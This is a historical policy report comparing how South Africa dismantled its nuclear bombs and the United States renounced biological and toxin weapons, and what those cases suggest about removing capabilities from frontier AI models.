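# Dismantling a Proven Capability: Historical Cases and What They Show for Frontier AI

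## What it means to dismantle a capability, and which cases count

On 24 March 1993, South African president F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had secretly built six nuclear weapons and had since destroyed them. South Africa is still the only state to have voluntarily dismantled a nuclear arsenal it had built itself, as the FW de Klerk Foundation noted in *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* (2023). Cases in which a state or an institution gave up something dangerous or powerful that it already had raise the questions of why it did so, how the dismantling was verified, and which lessons apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

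In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to create a federal agency that would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities" from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligent ones. The bill has not become law. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, does not define removal, which could mean different things depending on what a capability consists of.

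### Six layers

A capability is the ability to do a thing on demand. It is proven if tests, production or service have shown that it works, and unproven if it exists only on paper. It depends on six layers: devices, materials, production plant, designs and records, skilled people, and an organisation that pays and directs them. A government can remove some layers and leave others in place, as South Africa did.

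South Africa's dismantling can be reconstructed layer by layer from several accounts. *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993) lists the main steps. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that ran the dismantling, gives dates and technical detail. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, has published estimates of the weapons themselves. The state-run Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) enriched the uranium, and Armscor, the state arms manufacturer, built most of the bombs. The explosive was highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium with at least 20 percent of the isotope U-235.

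| Layer | What South Africa had in 1989 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Six finished bombs and a seventh in parts | The AEC and Armscor took them apart between July 1990 and mid-1991 |
| Materials | HEU, an estimated 50 to 60 kg in each bomb | Armscor recast it and the AEC took it into storage |
| Production plant | A pilot enrichment plant, a larger semi-commercial one, and Armscor's bomb facilities | The pilot plant closed in February 1990; the larger plant ran until March 1995; Armscor's buildings went over to non-nuclear work |
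| Designs and records | Weapon designs and the operating records of the plants | The two bodies destroyed the design information; inspectors later gained access to plant records |
| Skilled people | Staff of the AEC and Armscor | De Klerk announced no measure; the AEC went on with enrichment research, now using lasers |
| Organisation | A secret programme under the head of government | The programme ended; both parent bodies carried on |

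Some layers are much harder to replace than others. In South Africa, the HEU took longer to produce than the bomb mechanism. Work on the pilot enrichment plant began in 1971, and the AEC drew the first HEU from it only in January 1978. The AEC had finished a full-scale bomb, lacking only the uranium, in 1977. From 1982 Armscor completed less than one bomb a year because the plant supplied HEU no faster. The government destroyed the mechanisms but kept the HEU, some 300 to 360 kg if NTI's estimate per bomb is right. De Klerk called the HEU an asset and planned to use it to make medical isotopes, and NTI still lists civilian HEU in the country. The obstacles to making a new bomb from that stock were the loss of the weapon designs and regular visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material and facilities.

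Irreversibility is a matter of degree, measured by how long it would take to rebuild a capability, how much that would cost and how visible it would be. Diplomats have argued over the word for a quarter of a century, and Mayhew (2025), in *Governing the Atom Brief 9*, finds that their shared understanding of it remains rather general. Three researchers at the British organisation VERTIC went further in a 2011 study for the Swiss government, proposing a scale that Ritchie (2023) describes in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. It runs from taking apart every warhead while keeping the components and factories to abandoning the weapons and all means of making them. South Africa falls somewhere between the two ends. Ritchie adds that no process can guarantee irreversibility, since a state determined to rearm whatever the time and cost will probably manage it.

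Ritchie groups the elements of a weapons complex into materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. All but meanings map onto the six layers. Meanings are shared beliefs about what a weapon is for, and they affect whether a state wants to rebuild more than whether it can. He argues that the other elements may lie dormant after they are separated, and that they can be reconnected as long as they survive. He borrows the terms weak decline, where production stops but everything else stays in place, and strong decline, where the materials are gone and the people who knew how to use them have left or died. Tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by doing and documents don't capture, matters most here because it fades without practice, even if nobody decides to give it up. In the 1990s the United States meant to keep its nuclear arsenal, yet expertise and senior officials' interest declined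 until the government acted to reverse the loss.

### Cancelling, withdrawing, renouncing, dismantling

Cancellation, withdrawal from service, renunciation and dismantlement are different ways of giving something up. Cancellation stops a project before the capability exists. Withdrawal from service ends the use of a system but keeps the means to use it again, as when an air force stores its bombers in the desert. Renunciation is a declared decision not to have or use a capability, whether or not anything has been destroyed. Dismantlement is the physical destruction or conversion of the means that make up the capability. The definition includes conversion because much of what supports a weapon, such as a workshop or a laboratory, has other uses, and owners seldom demolish it.

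A state can renounce a weapon before or after dismantling it, or do one without the other. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the following years. South Africa took its nuclear bombs apart first, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons in July 1991, and admitted to the bombs only in 1993. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and went on making them in secret. A declaration is therefore weak evidence that a state has dismantled anything, which is why arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow set out specific procedures for taking weapons systems apart. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (2025), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, explains that an agreement would lose much or all of its effect if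 one party could rebuild its weapons, openly or in secret.

Cancellations are far more common than dismantlements. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists many technologies that governments delayed, abandoned or never built, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" weapons and most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. The list is good evidence that states do not always build what they can. It is weaker evidence about dismantlement, because a government that drops a plan has no arsenal to account for, usually has no large workforce to disperse, and gives up benefits it has only imagined. Frontier AI differs from a dropped plan because it already exists and its owners sell it.

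### How far each capability had got

This report sorts the cases into five levels by how much the owner had to lose, from least to most: designed, partly tested, produced, in service (held ready or used daily), and used in combat.

| Case | Highest rung reached | What existed when the owner stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Project Orion, a US nuclear-bomb-driven spacecraft (1958–65) | Tested in part | Designs, component tests and small flying models |
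| Libya's nuclear weapons programme (to 2003) | Tested in part | Enrichment equipment and weapon drawings, no bomb |
| Iraq's nuclear weapons programme (to 1991) | Tested in part | Enrichment plant and weapon research, no bomb |
| Soviet biological weapons programme (continued after 1972) | Produced | Agents, weapons and large hidden factories |
| Safeguard, a US missile defence system (1975–76) | In service | One working site, in North Dakota |
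| US biological arsenal (to 1969) | In service | Filled weapons, stocks of agent and a production plant |
| South African nuclear weapons (to 1989) | In service | Six bombs that aircraft could carry |
| AI models that companies have withdrawn | In service | Products already open to the public |
| Iraq's chemical weapons (to 1991) | Used in anger | Stocks and factories, after use against Iran |

The United States and South Africa held their weapons ready and never used them in war. South Africa had a three-phase strategy that began with silence, moved to a private warning to a power such as the United States, and ended with a public announcement or an underground test. According to Stumpf, it never went beyond the first phase. South Africa also never set off a nuclear device. It abandoned its test site in the Kalahari in August 1977 under pressure from the superpowers, and even a planned trial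 with depleted uranium did not take place. A capability can therefore be held ready without a full test. Every calculation by South Africa's engineers indicated that the weapons its leaders gave up would work.

Project Orion is a borderline case. Dyson, a physicist who worked on it, wrote in *Death of a Project* (1965) that the spacecraft "has, of course, never been built" and that the work consisted of physics experiments, component tests, design studies and theory. He later conceded, in *Experiments with Bomb-Propelled Spaceship Models* (1972), that he had left out the models that flew. These were about three feet across and weighed 300 pounds, and the *San Diego Reader* recounts that the first two broke up in 1959 before a third rose to about 100 feet and came down by parachute. The models were driven by chemical explosives, so the tests showed that a craft could ride a series of blasts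 but did not test nuclear propulsion. Orion is therefore closer to cancellation than to dismantlement, and its lessons are about how funders stop promising work.

### What frontier AI consists of

A current AI model is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. They train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and software adjusts the connections whenever the network makes mistakes. The strengths of the connections are recorded as numbers called model weights. The first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips, which are processors designed to do many calculations at once. Developing a leading system from scratch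 costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Once training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone with that file and suitable chips can run the model.

Most leading companies keep that file to themselves and let customers send requests to it over the internet. Others publish it for download, which makes the model open-weight. Publication cannot be undone. Websites can take the file down, which deters casual users, but copies remain on other people's machines. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, puts the gap at only a few months.

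The six layers fit frontier AI reasonably well. Weights correspond to devices, training data to materials, and data centres full of chips to production plant. Training code and notes on which methods worked correspond to designs and records. Skilled people and an organisation are as necessary as they were at Armscor. Open-weight developers usually publish the weights but withhold the training code and data.

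The comparison fails in some places that matter for dismantlement. South Africa's auditor, a retired professor of nuclear physics, W. L. Mouton, had to account for every gram of nuclear material. Model weights are harder to account for than uranium because the same file can be in many places at once, and deleting one copy doesn't affect the others. Chips belong to two layers, since the owner needs them both to make a model and to run it. Taking them away would disable existing models and prevent new ones, provided no one else had enough chips.

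A finished model can also help to make another. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Because the technique needs an existing teacher, it gives more developers access to frontier capabilities but does not advance them. A bomb can't be used to make another bomb in this way. Sanders and Casar seem to have considered capabilities within easy reach of an existing system, because their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts as superintelligent any system that someone could easily modify to reach the threshold.

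### What the evidence can and cannot show

Government records are the best source for when officials decided and what reasons they gave. The signed order to begin dismantling, the Republic of South Africa's *Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons* (1990), is dated 26 February 1990, three years before the public heard of it, so De Klerk did not invent the policy for his speech. Officials' actual motives are harder to establish. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), a secret intelligence brief from the day after the speech, gave reduced regional threats as the reason for dismantling, but it was repeating De Klerk's explanation and so does not corroborate it. Memoirs and talks by participants add details missing from the files, but participants also have reputations to protect, and Stumpf was describing his own work.

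Inspectors establish what was there when they looked. In September 1993, the IAEA found it reasonable to conclude that the highly enriched uranium South Africa had declared matched what its pilot plant could have produced. That finding covers quantities of uranium but not what a former bomb designer remembers. An accurate finding can also leave out the most important fact. In September 1992, the agency had reported that nothing suggested South Africa's list of nuclear materials and facilities was incomplete. The treaty did not require the government to mention weapons it had already dismantled, and the government did not disclose them for another six months.

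Some cases are also missing from the historical record. Maas points out that abandoned technologies tend to survive as footnotes and that undocumented ones aren't counted, so historians probably underestimate restraint. For dismantlement, the bias runs in both directions. Quiet successes go missing, as do failures that the owner still conceals, while successes that a government chose to announce are easy to find. South Africa might have been missing too, since its government at first hoped never to admit to the programme and changed course under growing international scrutiny, according to South African History Online. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission also found, in *Volume One Chapter Eight* of its report, that the former government had systematically destroyed a huge body of state records to keep them from its successor, although many crucial papers survived, including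 Cabinet minutes.

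## Government records: why the United States gave up biological weapons

The American government has declassified much of its record of the decision to give up biological weapons. These documents are especially important because President Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, were central to the decision but left it out of their memoirs, as Wampler (2001) notes in his introduction to a collection of the documents in *The September 11th Sourcebooks*. Mauroni (2014) reprints others in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, including minutes of the meetings where officials debated the decision. The historians Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan studied the decision in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009) and found that Nixon treated it as a military and political calculation.

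### The arsenal in 1969

The biological weapons programme was about 25 years old when Nixon took office. Its scientists worked mainly at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and its production plant was at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. Living agents lose strength in storage, so the Army had to replenish its stock every year. The programme was small by military standards. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the President that the stockpile amounted to pounds, not tons, that agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year, and that 80 percent of the programme was research, development and testing.

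Accounts differ on how well the weapons worked. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a programme that had finally succeeded just as Nixon ended it. Officials at the time were less confident. In October 1969, Vincent McRae of the White House science office told colleagues that they had little data for judging the weapons' effectiveness, even against an island. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, speaking for the Joint Chiefs at the same meeting, said the country held no militarily significant quantity of lethal agent. In December, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wrote that the United States had no biological warfare capability at all. By then the President had renounced the weapons and Laird wanted officials to speak only of "biological research", so his memo is poor evidence of what had existed. The country did have a capability, in its filled weapons and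 the plant at Pine Bluff, but it was small and the government's own experts found it hard to assess.

### From dead sheep to a policy review

In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, after a test of nerve agent, a chemical weapon. Most of the other scandals of the period also involved chemicals. The Army was dumping old chemical munitions at sea, and American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. But the press, Congress and the government spoke of chemical and biological warfare as a single subject, "CBW", so anger over the sheep extended to the biological programme. That programme also had its own controversies, including tests on human volunteers.

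On 30 April 1969 Laird asked Kissinger for an immediate review by the National Security Council (NSC), the President's forum for foreign and military policy, because he expected criticism of the programmes to grow. Kissinger replied on 9 May that he shared the concern. On 28 May he issued National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59), which ordered the first review of the policy in more than 15 years. The departments had to examine the foreign threat and the usefulness, testing and stockpiling of the weapons. They also had to consider whether the United States should ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the first use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

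The Defense Department was late with its contribution, and Kissinger extended the deadline to 5 October, according to the summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Meanwhile, in July, Britain proposed a treaty that would ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones and require states to destroy their stocks. Over the summer, the President's Science Advisory Committee finished its own study and recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it, destroy the existing stockpile and never build another. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed these findings and sent them to Kissinger on 22 October. He wanted wide publicity for any such decision because he thought years of inconsistent policy had left the public cynical. Kissinger was also hearing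 from Matthew Meselson, a biologist and former Harvard colleague, who argued in his papers that the weapons carried high risks and had little use.

On 30 October Kissinger chaired a meeting of the NSC's Review Group, where officials from each agency prepared the issues for the President. He asked Vannoy why the country would need biological weapons if it was going to use nuclear ones, and whether anyone could be sure an epidemic would stay on one side of a border. Vannoy said the answer to the first question depended on the degree of destruction desired. The revised interagency report of 10 November set out the arguments on each side. The government later released it in two versions with different passages blacked out, and Wampler prints both.

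### The options and the Joint Chiefs' case

The full NSC met on the afternoon of 18 November 1969. The day before, Kissinger had sent Nixon a paper with four options for the biological programme:

1. keep a full capability, with both lethal and incapacitating weapons (the latter meant to make people ill for days without usually killing them);
2. keep incapacitating weapons only;
3. keep only research and development, for both offensive and defensive purposes;
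4. keep only research and development for defence, with enough offensive work to guard against technological surprise.

Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported the fourth option, and Kissinger recommended it.

Wheeler argued for the first. He said the weapons were valuable mainly because they deterred others from using theirs. If deterrence failed, a United States without biological weapons could respond only with a massive conventional attack or with nuclear weapons, and a nuclear response risked further escalation. The programme cost little. Pine Bluff could begin production in 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years. The United States also had no good way to check what its enemies possessed. Vannoy had also argued in October that if the superpowers ever agreed to strict limits on nuclear arms, the Soviet Union might be left with a strong biological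 arsenal that the United States could not match.

The estimate of two to three years was the closest the officials came to measuring how hard closure would be to reverse, and they were unsure of it. In October Richard Pedersen of the State Department had asked whether ordinary medical or pharmaceutical plants could produce the agents in wartime. Vannoy first said that commercial plants could not meet the control and packaging requirements, then agreed that adapting them might shorten the delay. He thought a delivery system would be as hard to develop as the agents were to produce. Nobody at either meeting treated closure as permanent. The Joint Chiefs considered the delay dangerous, but the other agencies were willing to accept it.

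### Why the Joint Chiefs lost

Wheeler weakened his own case before the meeting ended by saying that the Chiefs did not feel as strongly about biological weapons as about chemical ones. He said they would like to see a minimal research programme directed at defence, which was close to the option he had come to oppose. Laird, the civilian head of the same department, told the Council that biological weapons had no deterrent quality and that the country should renounce them. He had told Kissinger by telephone the evening before that nobody could support biological warfare. The programme's budget was also too small to win it strong support in the armed services. In October Kissinger had remarked that the programme's low priority was a kind of tacit arms control, because attention from senior officials sometimes brings a programme more resources.

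Nuclear weapons weakened the case for keeping biological weapons as a deterrent. One argument the interagency report listed against a lethal biological capability was that the country did not appear to need one to deter a strategic biological attack. Mauroni, a former Army chemical officer who directed an Air Force centre on unconventional weapons, calls this a popular but insufficient explanation. An enemy might attack American troops with germs on a scale too small for any president to answer with nuclear weapons, and a country unable to reply in kind would then have to escalate or do nothing. DuBridge gave the Council a partial answer when he said that retaliation in kind would come too late to affect a battle, since perhaps two weeks would pass before an attack showed its effects and a biological reply would take another two. He preferred a chemical response to a nuclear one. The Chiefs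 were therefore right that there was a gap between conventional and nuclear war, but the United States could already fill it with chemical weapons, which acted faster.

Keeping that weapon was one of Laird's main concerns. He warned the Council that it was falling into a trap by discussing the two kinds together, because people who opposed biological warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare, which he considered necessary for deterrence. He had been telling his staff since the summer to stop saying "CBW". Congress gave him reason to worry. A law restricting the transport and open-air testing of the agents took effect on 19 November, the day after the meeting, according to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970). Nixon agreed to separate the two subjects, and the first paragraph of his order abolished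 the term CBW. The order also kept a chemical arsenal for retaliation, including the stocks in West Germany. According to Mauroni, however, Congress and others went on treating the weapons as one subject, and plans to modernise the chemical arsenal met severe resistance.

The government papers hardly mention a motive that later accounts often stress. Biological weapons are cheap, so a superpower with a nuclear arsenal gains little from them and loses a great deal if weaker states acquire them. The argument is good, but nobody raised it in the minutes of 18 November, and it is not among the interagency report's arguments for and against keeping the weapons. The closest argument in the papers dates from early 1970, when Gerard Smith, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, warned that American interest in one class of agents might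 stimulate interest elsewhere. Meselson or others may well have persuaded Kissinger of the wider point in private, but the written evidence suggests it mattered much less than the weapons' poor military value and the wish to protect the chemical arsenal.

Public opinion came up at every stage of the review. Laird had asked for the review because he expected criticism, and DuBridge told the Council that public interest was great. Nixon called public relations very important and asked for a positive statement that would show leadership while keeping national security in mind. Foreign opinion also favored such a statement, although Richardson saw no significant international pressure to get rid of chemical stockpiles. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, had warned Kissinger that an unsettled American position would make things considerably difficult for his delegation. The State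 Department's historians write that the announcement was meant to ease Senate ratification of the Geneva Protocol, which did not happen in Nixon's first term.

The Joint Chiefs were right that the United States could not verify what other countries were doing. Vannoy had said that without inspections on the ground it had no ability at all to tell whether another country could produce biological weapons, and an official who gave the CIA's view agreed. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, had prepared a briefing for the November meeting in which he began by calling American knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions very limited. The United States gave up the arsenal despite this uncertainty because the other agencies thought the weapons added little even if the Soviet Union had them. Pedersen concluded in October that if Washington was going to limit itself anyway, it could support a treaty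 for whatever it might get in return. The Soviet programme continued in secret.

### The announcement and its wording

Nixon announced the decision on 25 November 1969, but sources disagree about where. Wampler places the announcement at Fort Detrick. According to notes in the government's edition of the records, however, Nixon explained his decisions to members of Congress over breakfast at the White House and spoke to the press afterwards. Tucker and Mahan also place the announcement at the White House.

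Nixon said biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might produce global epidemics. He announced that the United States would renounce them all, confine its research to defence and dispose of its stocks. His advisers did worry about epidemics, since DuBridge had told the Council that nobody knew how the agents would spread. But Nixon's own recorded remarks were mostly about presentation, treaties and tear gas. He had opened the meeting by calling the subject difficult and unpleasant and saying that the government knew little about it. After the announcement he had Kissinger brief the White House staff on the achievement. H. R. Haldeman, his chief of staff, wrote in his diary that the message was that Lyndon Johnson could not have done it.

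This fits Tucker and Mahan's account of the decision as a calculation. Nixon also told the public that the decision would not leave the country open to surprise, because the intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes. Helms's briefing suggests that Nixon had little basis for such a firm assurance.

The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), or NSDM 35, gives the full text of the order that carried out the policy on the same day. The order renounces lethal and incapacitating biological warfare and limits the programme to research and development for defensive purposes, such as immunisation. It also permits research into "those offensive aspects" of biological agents that scientists need to understand to decide on defences.

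That exception had a practical reason. The interagency report accepted that no defensive programme could avoid some offensive work, because researchers have to know what they are defending against. Officials had trouble saying where the exception ended. McRae told the Review Group in January 1970 that defensive research would allow everything short of engineering development, such as building spray tanks. When Kissinger asked whether a foreign government could tell a defensive programme from a full one, Vannoy said it could not without fairly full inspection. In July Michael Guhin, a member of Kissinger's staff, was still reporting confusion over how much secret research the new policy required, and he cited Kissinger's own statements as evidence. The first annual review, which reached Nixon in February 1971, fourteen months after the government renounced the weapons, still proposed a new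 committee to define the research programme more precisely.

### The toxin loophole

NSDM 35 did not mention toxins, which are poisons that living organisms make. A toxin cannot reproduce, and its victims cannot infect anyone else. It resembles a chemical weapon in those respects, but in 1969 the military could produce the toxins it was interested in only by growing organisms, much as it produced biological agents. The Defense Department classed toxins as chemicals. Under that classification, Nixon had not renounced them, and the military's laboratories could plan to continue weapons work with much of the same equipment.

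The gap soon became public when *The New York Times* reported that agencies disagreed over whether toxins were chemical or biological weapons. On 31 December 1969, Kissinger ordered a study. In January, Meselson circulated a paper titled "What Policy for Toxins?", which the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists among the key documents. Very little was at stake militarily, because the United States held a small stock of toxins for research and some old munitions that it already planned to scrap, and it had no plant for producing toxins in quantity.

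At the Review Group on 29 January 1970, Kissinger began by asking what a toxin was. McRae proposed that an agent is biological if it reproduces and chemical if it does not, the view DuBridge had taken in December. Toxins do not reproduce, so this test made them chemical. But McRae himself asked whether making them by biological means would indirectly return the country to biological production. Frank Shakespeare, the director of the US Information Agency, which handled the government's publicity abroad, thought it would undermine the whole effect of the President's statement. The group then considered a second test, based on how the toxin had been made.

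| Option for toxins | Who backed it | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the right to make them by any method | Admiral Thomas Moorer, for the military | They might prove useful, and research had barely begun |
| Give up toxins grown from organisms, but keep the right to make them by chemical synthesis | Kissinger, DuBridge and David Packard, the deputy defense secretary | It honoured the November decision and protected the chemical arsenal |
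| Give up all toxin weapons | Richardson, Smith and Shakespeare | It left no apparent loophole and would be the most acceptable to the public |

The middle option had a flaw that several people noticed. A synthetic toxin is the same substance as a natural one. Shakespeare asked what would stop people from producing toxins biologically and saying they had used chemistry, and Kissinger suggested closing the biological plants. That might have worked in the United States, but Kissinger conceded in his memo to Nixon that another country could make the same false claim and that inspectors would find it harder to check a treaty.

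Kissinger still recommended the compromise. He was not convinced that toxins had much military use, but he wanted to keep the option until research had shown their potential. He also feared that if the United States voluntarily gave up one chemical weapon, critics would ask why it did not give up the rest.

Nixon chose to give up all toxin weapons. On the approval page of Kissinger's memo, someone wrote "Option III" above the President's initials. Tucker and Mahan attribute the words to Nixon, while the official editors say only that they don't know whose handwriting it is. The decision itself is certain, because the White House announced it on 14 February 1970 and the formal order, NSDM 44, followed on 20 February. The order covered toxins made by either method and allowed only defensive research. Because the ban depended on the purpose of the work, nobody could escape it by changing the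 production process or calling the product a chemical.

Nixon had overruled the military, the Pentagon's civilian leaders, his science adviser and Kissinger in favour of officials who argued mainly from public and foreign opinion. This complicates Tucker and Mahan's finding but doesn't overturn it. Nixon gave up a weapon of doubtful value, and accepted some risk to the chemical arsenal, to protect the political credit he had earned in November. No released paper records his reasons in his own words. Most likely he was still weighing gains against losses, and appearances counted for more because the military loss was close to nothing.

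### Destruction without outside inspectors

Fort Detrick began cutting research and staff before the Army destroyed the stockpile. By late January 1970 it had reduced its research programme by about a third and its staff by about 15 percent. On 6 July Laird sent Nixon a plan to destroy all biological agents, toxins and associated weapons. He proposed to cut the research budget from about $20 million a year to $10 million, and to transfer the Army's biological laboratories at Fort Detrick and the production plant at Pine Bluff to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The Army destroyed the stockpile between May 1971 and May 1972, starting about 18 months after Nixon's announcement.

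Of the six layers of a capability, the government dealt most thoroughly with devices and materials. It converted the production plant to other uses, and part of Pine Bluff became the National Center for Toxicological Research, a civilian institute, in 1971. The organisation shrank and changed its purpose. Neither presidential order required anyone to destroy designs or records, and neither mentioned the people who had built the weapons, some of whom could continue in defensive research. The United States gave up its ability to produce biological weapons at 30 days' notice, but it kept much of the knowledge it would need to start again. The CIA also breached the order by keeping a small store of toxins, and the breach became public in 1975.

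No foreign or independent body checked the destruction. NSDM 35 gave the annual review to the Under Secretaries Committee, a group of senior officials from the departments that ran or supervised the programmes. In *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program*, its chairman, Irwin (1971), told Nixon that the committee would continue to monitor the work and report again in November. No treaty then required outside inspection. The British draft provided for UN investigations of alleged violations but not for on-site inspections, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectorate.

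DuBridge saw that other countries might doubt the destruction, and in December 1969 he urged Kissinger to publicise it well so that the world would keep believing the United States meant to carry out its new policy. Publicity could show that the Army was destroying the weapons it had declared, but not that the Army and other agencies had declared everything they had. Wampler writes that the permitted offensive research and the later disclosures about the CIA helped persuade Soviet officials that the United States had never given up its programme.

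## Archives and memoirs: why South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons

South African officials left far fewer papers about their decision than American officials did about theirs. They destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents on the nuclear programme, according to South African History Online. Historians therefore rely on surviving diplomatic files, foreign archives and participants' memories. *Disarming Apartheid* (Möser, 2024) draws on new South African documents and interviews, including one with F. W. de Klerk.

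The evidence suggests that South Africa had several motives. It lost its main reason for having the bombs when the war with Cuban forces in Angola ended, and the programme stopped when it did because de Klerk became president. He dismantled the bombs instead of storing them mainly because he wanted to end the country's international isolation. The prospect of a government led by the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, probably influenced how officials carried out the work more than most of them have admitted.

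### The programme

In 1971 the minister of mines approved research on nuclear explosives for civil uses such as excavation. Prime Minister John Vorster approved the development of a device in 1974. The engineers chose a gun-type design, which fires one piece of HEU into another so that together they can sustain a chain reaction. Each device held about 55 kg of HEU and weighed about a tonne, according to *South Africa's Secret Nuclear Weapons* (1994), a report by the American research institute ISIS. The engineers expected an explosion equal to 10,000 to 18,000 tons of TNT.

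*A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) counts only five of the six finished devices as weapons, because the first was suitable only for an underground test. Kelley, an American weapons engineer, examined the designs for the IAEA in 1993.

The government feared an attack by Soviet-backed forces, including the Cuban troops in Angola, who eventually numbered 50,000. It hoped that its planned private warning would make the United States intervene. In 1985 President P. W. Botha limited the programme to seven devices, partly because he saw that costs could rise sharply. Stumpf, the AEC official who ran the dismantling, thinks in retrospect that this limit may have been the first sign of a reversal.

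### From de Klerk's election to the announcement

Botha had a stroke in January 1989 and gave up the leadership of the ruling National Party, which chose de Klerk to replace him. Botha resigned as president in August, and de Klerk won the presidency in September. That month, according to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999), de Klerk told senior advisers that South Africa had to dismantle both apartheid and the nuclear programme to end its isolation. In November, a committee of officials from the AEC, Armscor and the armed forces recommended dismantling the programme, and the cabinet agreed.

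The AEC closed the pilot enrichment plant on 1 February 1990, and de Klerk's written order followed on 26 February. Planning took until July. Officials considered destroying one half of every bomb first, which would have disarmed the country sooner. De Klerk chose to dismantle one complete bomb at a time, so South Africa kept a deterrent until the last one was dismantled. Mouton, the project's auditor, also thought the slower method would help the staff get used to the decision.

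Armscor sent the recast HEU to the AEC at night. At first it posted military guards along the road, but it withdrew them when they attracted local attention. The work was essentially complete by the end of June 1991. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 10 July, while Armscor still held some of the HEU. The last shipment reached the AEC on the night of 5 September, and the agreement that allowed IAEA inspections took effect on 16 September.

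Armscor then cleaned out its main bomb building. Workers removed walls and broke up the concrete floor until radiation fell to background levels. One official told the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) that Armscor wanted the building clean enough that it could plausibly deny the programme.

Destroying the records took longer. The original plan was to finish the whole project, including destroying the documents, by September 1991 (van Wyk and Möser, 2019, in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*). ISIS found that design drawings, photographs and major non-nuclear parts still existed in 1992, when officials began to destroy many of them. They destroyed the last policy papers on 24 March 1993, the day de Klerk told parliament about the bombs, and kept destroying less important components into 1994.

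### What each explanation would lead us to expect

Participants and historians have offered six main explanations. Each leads to different expectations about the date of the order, the secrecy and the destruction of records.

| Main cause | When the order should have come | Reason for secrecy | Reason to destroy records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Soviet and Cuban threat ended | After the peace accords of December 1988 | None once the bombs were gone | None |
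| The bombs had little military use | At almost any time | Embarrassment at most | None |
| The government wanted to end its isolation | When reform at home made the NPT worth joining | Only if disclosure might delay acceptance | To reassure others that designs would not spread |
| The United States applied pressure | After a new American threat or offer | To avoid admitting past deception | To satisfy Washington, which would want proof |
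| A new president distrusted the programme | Soon after September 1989 | To avoid opposition at home | To make the decision hard to reverse |
| Leaders did not want the ANC to inherit the bombs | Before a transfer of power | To keep the ANC from learning of them | To stop a successor from rebuilding them |

### The end of the war and the limits of the bomb

On 22 December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed accords in New York that provided for Cuban troops to leave Angola and for Namibia, which South Africa ruled, to become independent. Stumpf argues that the bombs then became superfluous and could even be a liability. Möser also gives most weight to the end of the Cold War. According to MacKinnon's (2025) review, *Robin E. Möser. Disarming Apartheid*, Möser concludes that the declining threat from neighbours aligned with the Soviet Union and Cuba enabled de Klerk to dismantle the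 arsenal and persuade the white security establishment to accept the NPT.

The accords came before de Klerk's decision, but some accounts also support this explanation with events that happened too late to have caused it. Foreign Affairs' *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (1993) and NTI both include the collapse of the Soviet Union among the causes, but the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, after South Africa had taken its last bomb apart. Namibia became independent in March 1990, a month after the order to dismantle the bombs. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, two months after de Klerk told his advisers that the programme had to end, so it cannot have given him the idea, though it may have made the cabinet's approval that month easier.

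But they did not stop the programme while Botha was in office. Armscor was completing a new weapons complex, Advena, when de Klerk cancelled the work in 1989. Advena could have produced two or three weapons a year, and ISIS reports that Armscor planned to replace all seven devices with improved ones by 2000. Botha was ill for much of the period between the accords and his resignation, so it is unclear whether he would have ended the programme later. De Klerk also kept a working deterrent until the last bomb was dismantled, which suggests that the government was not certain the danger had passed.

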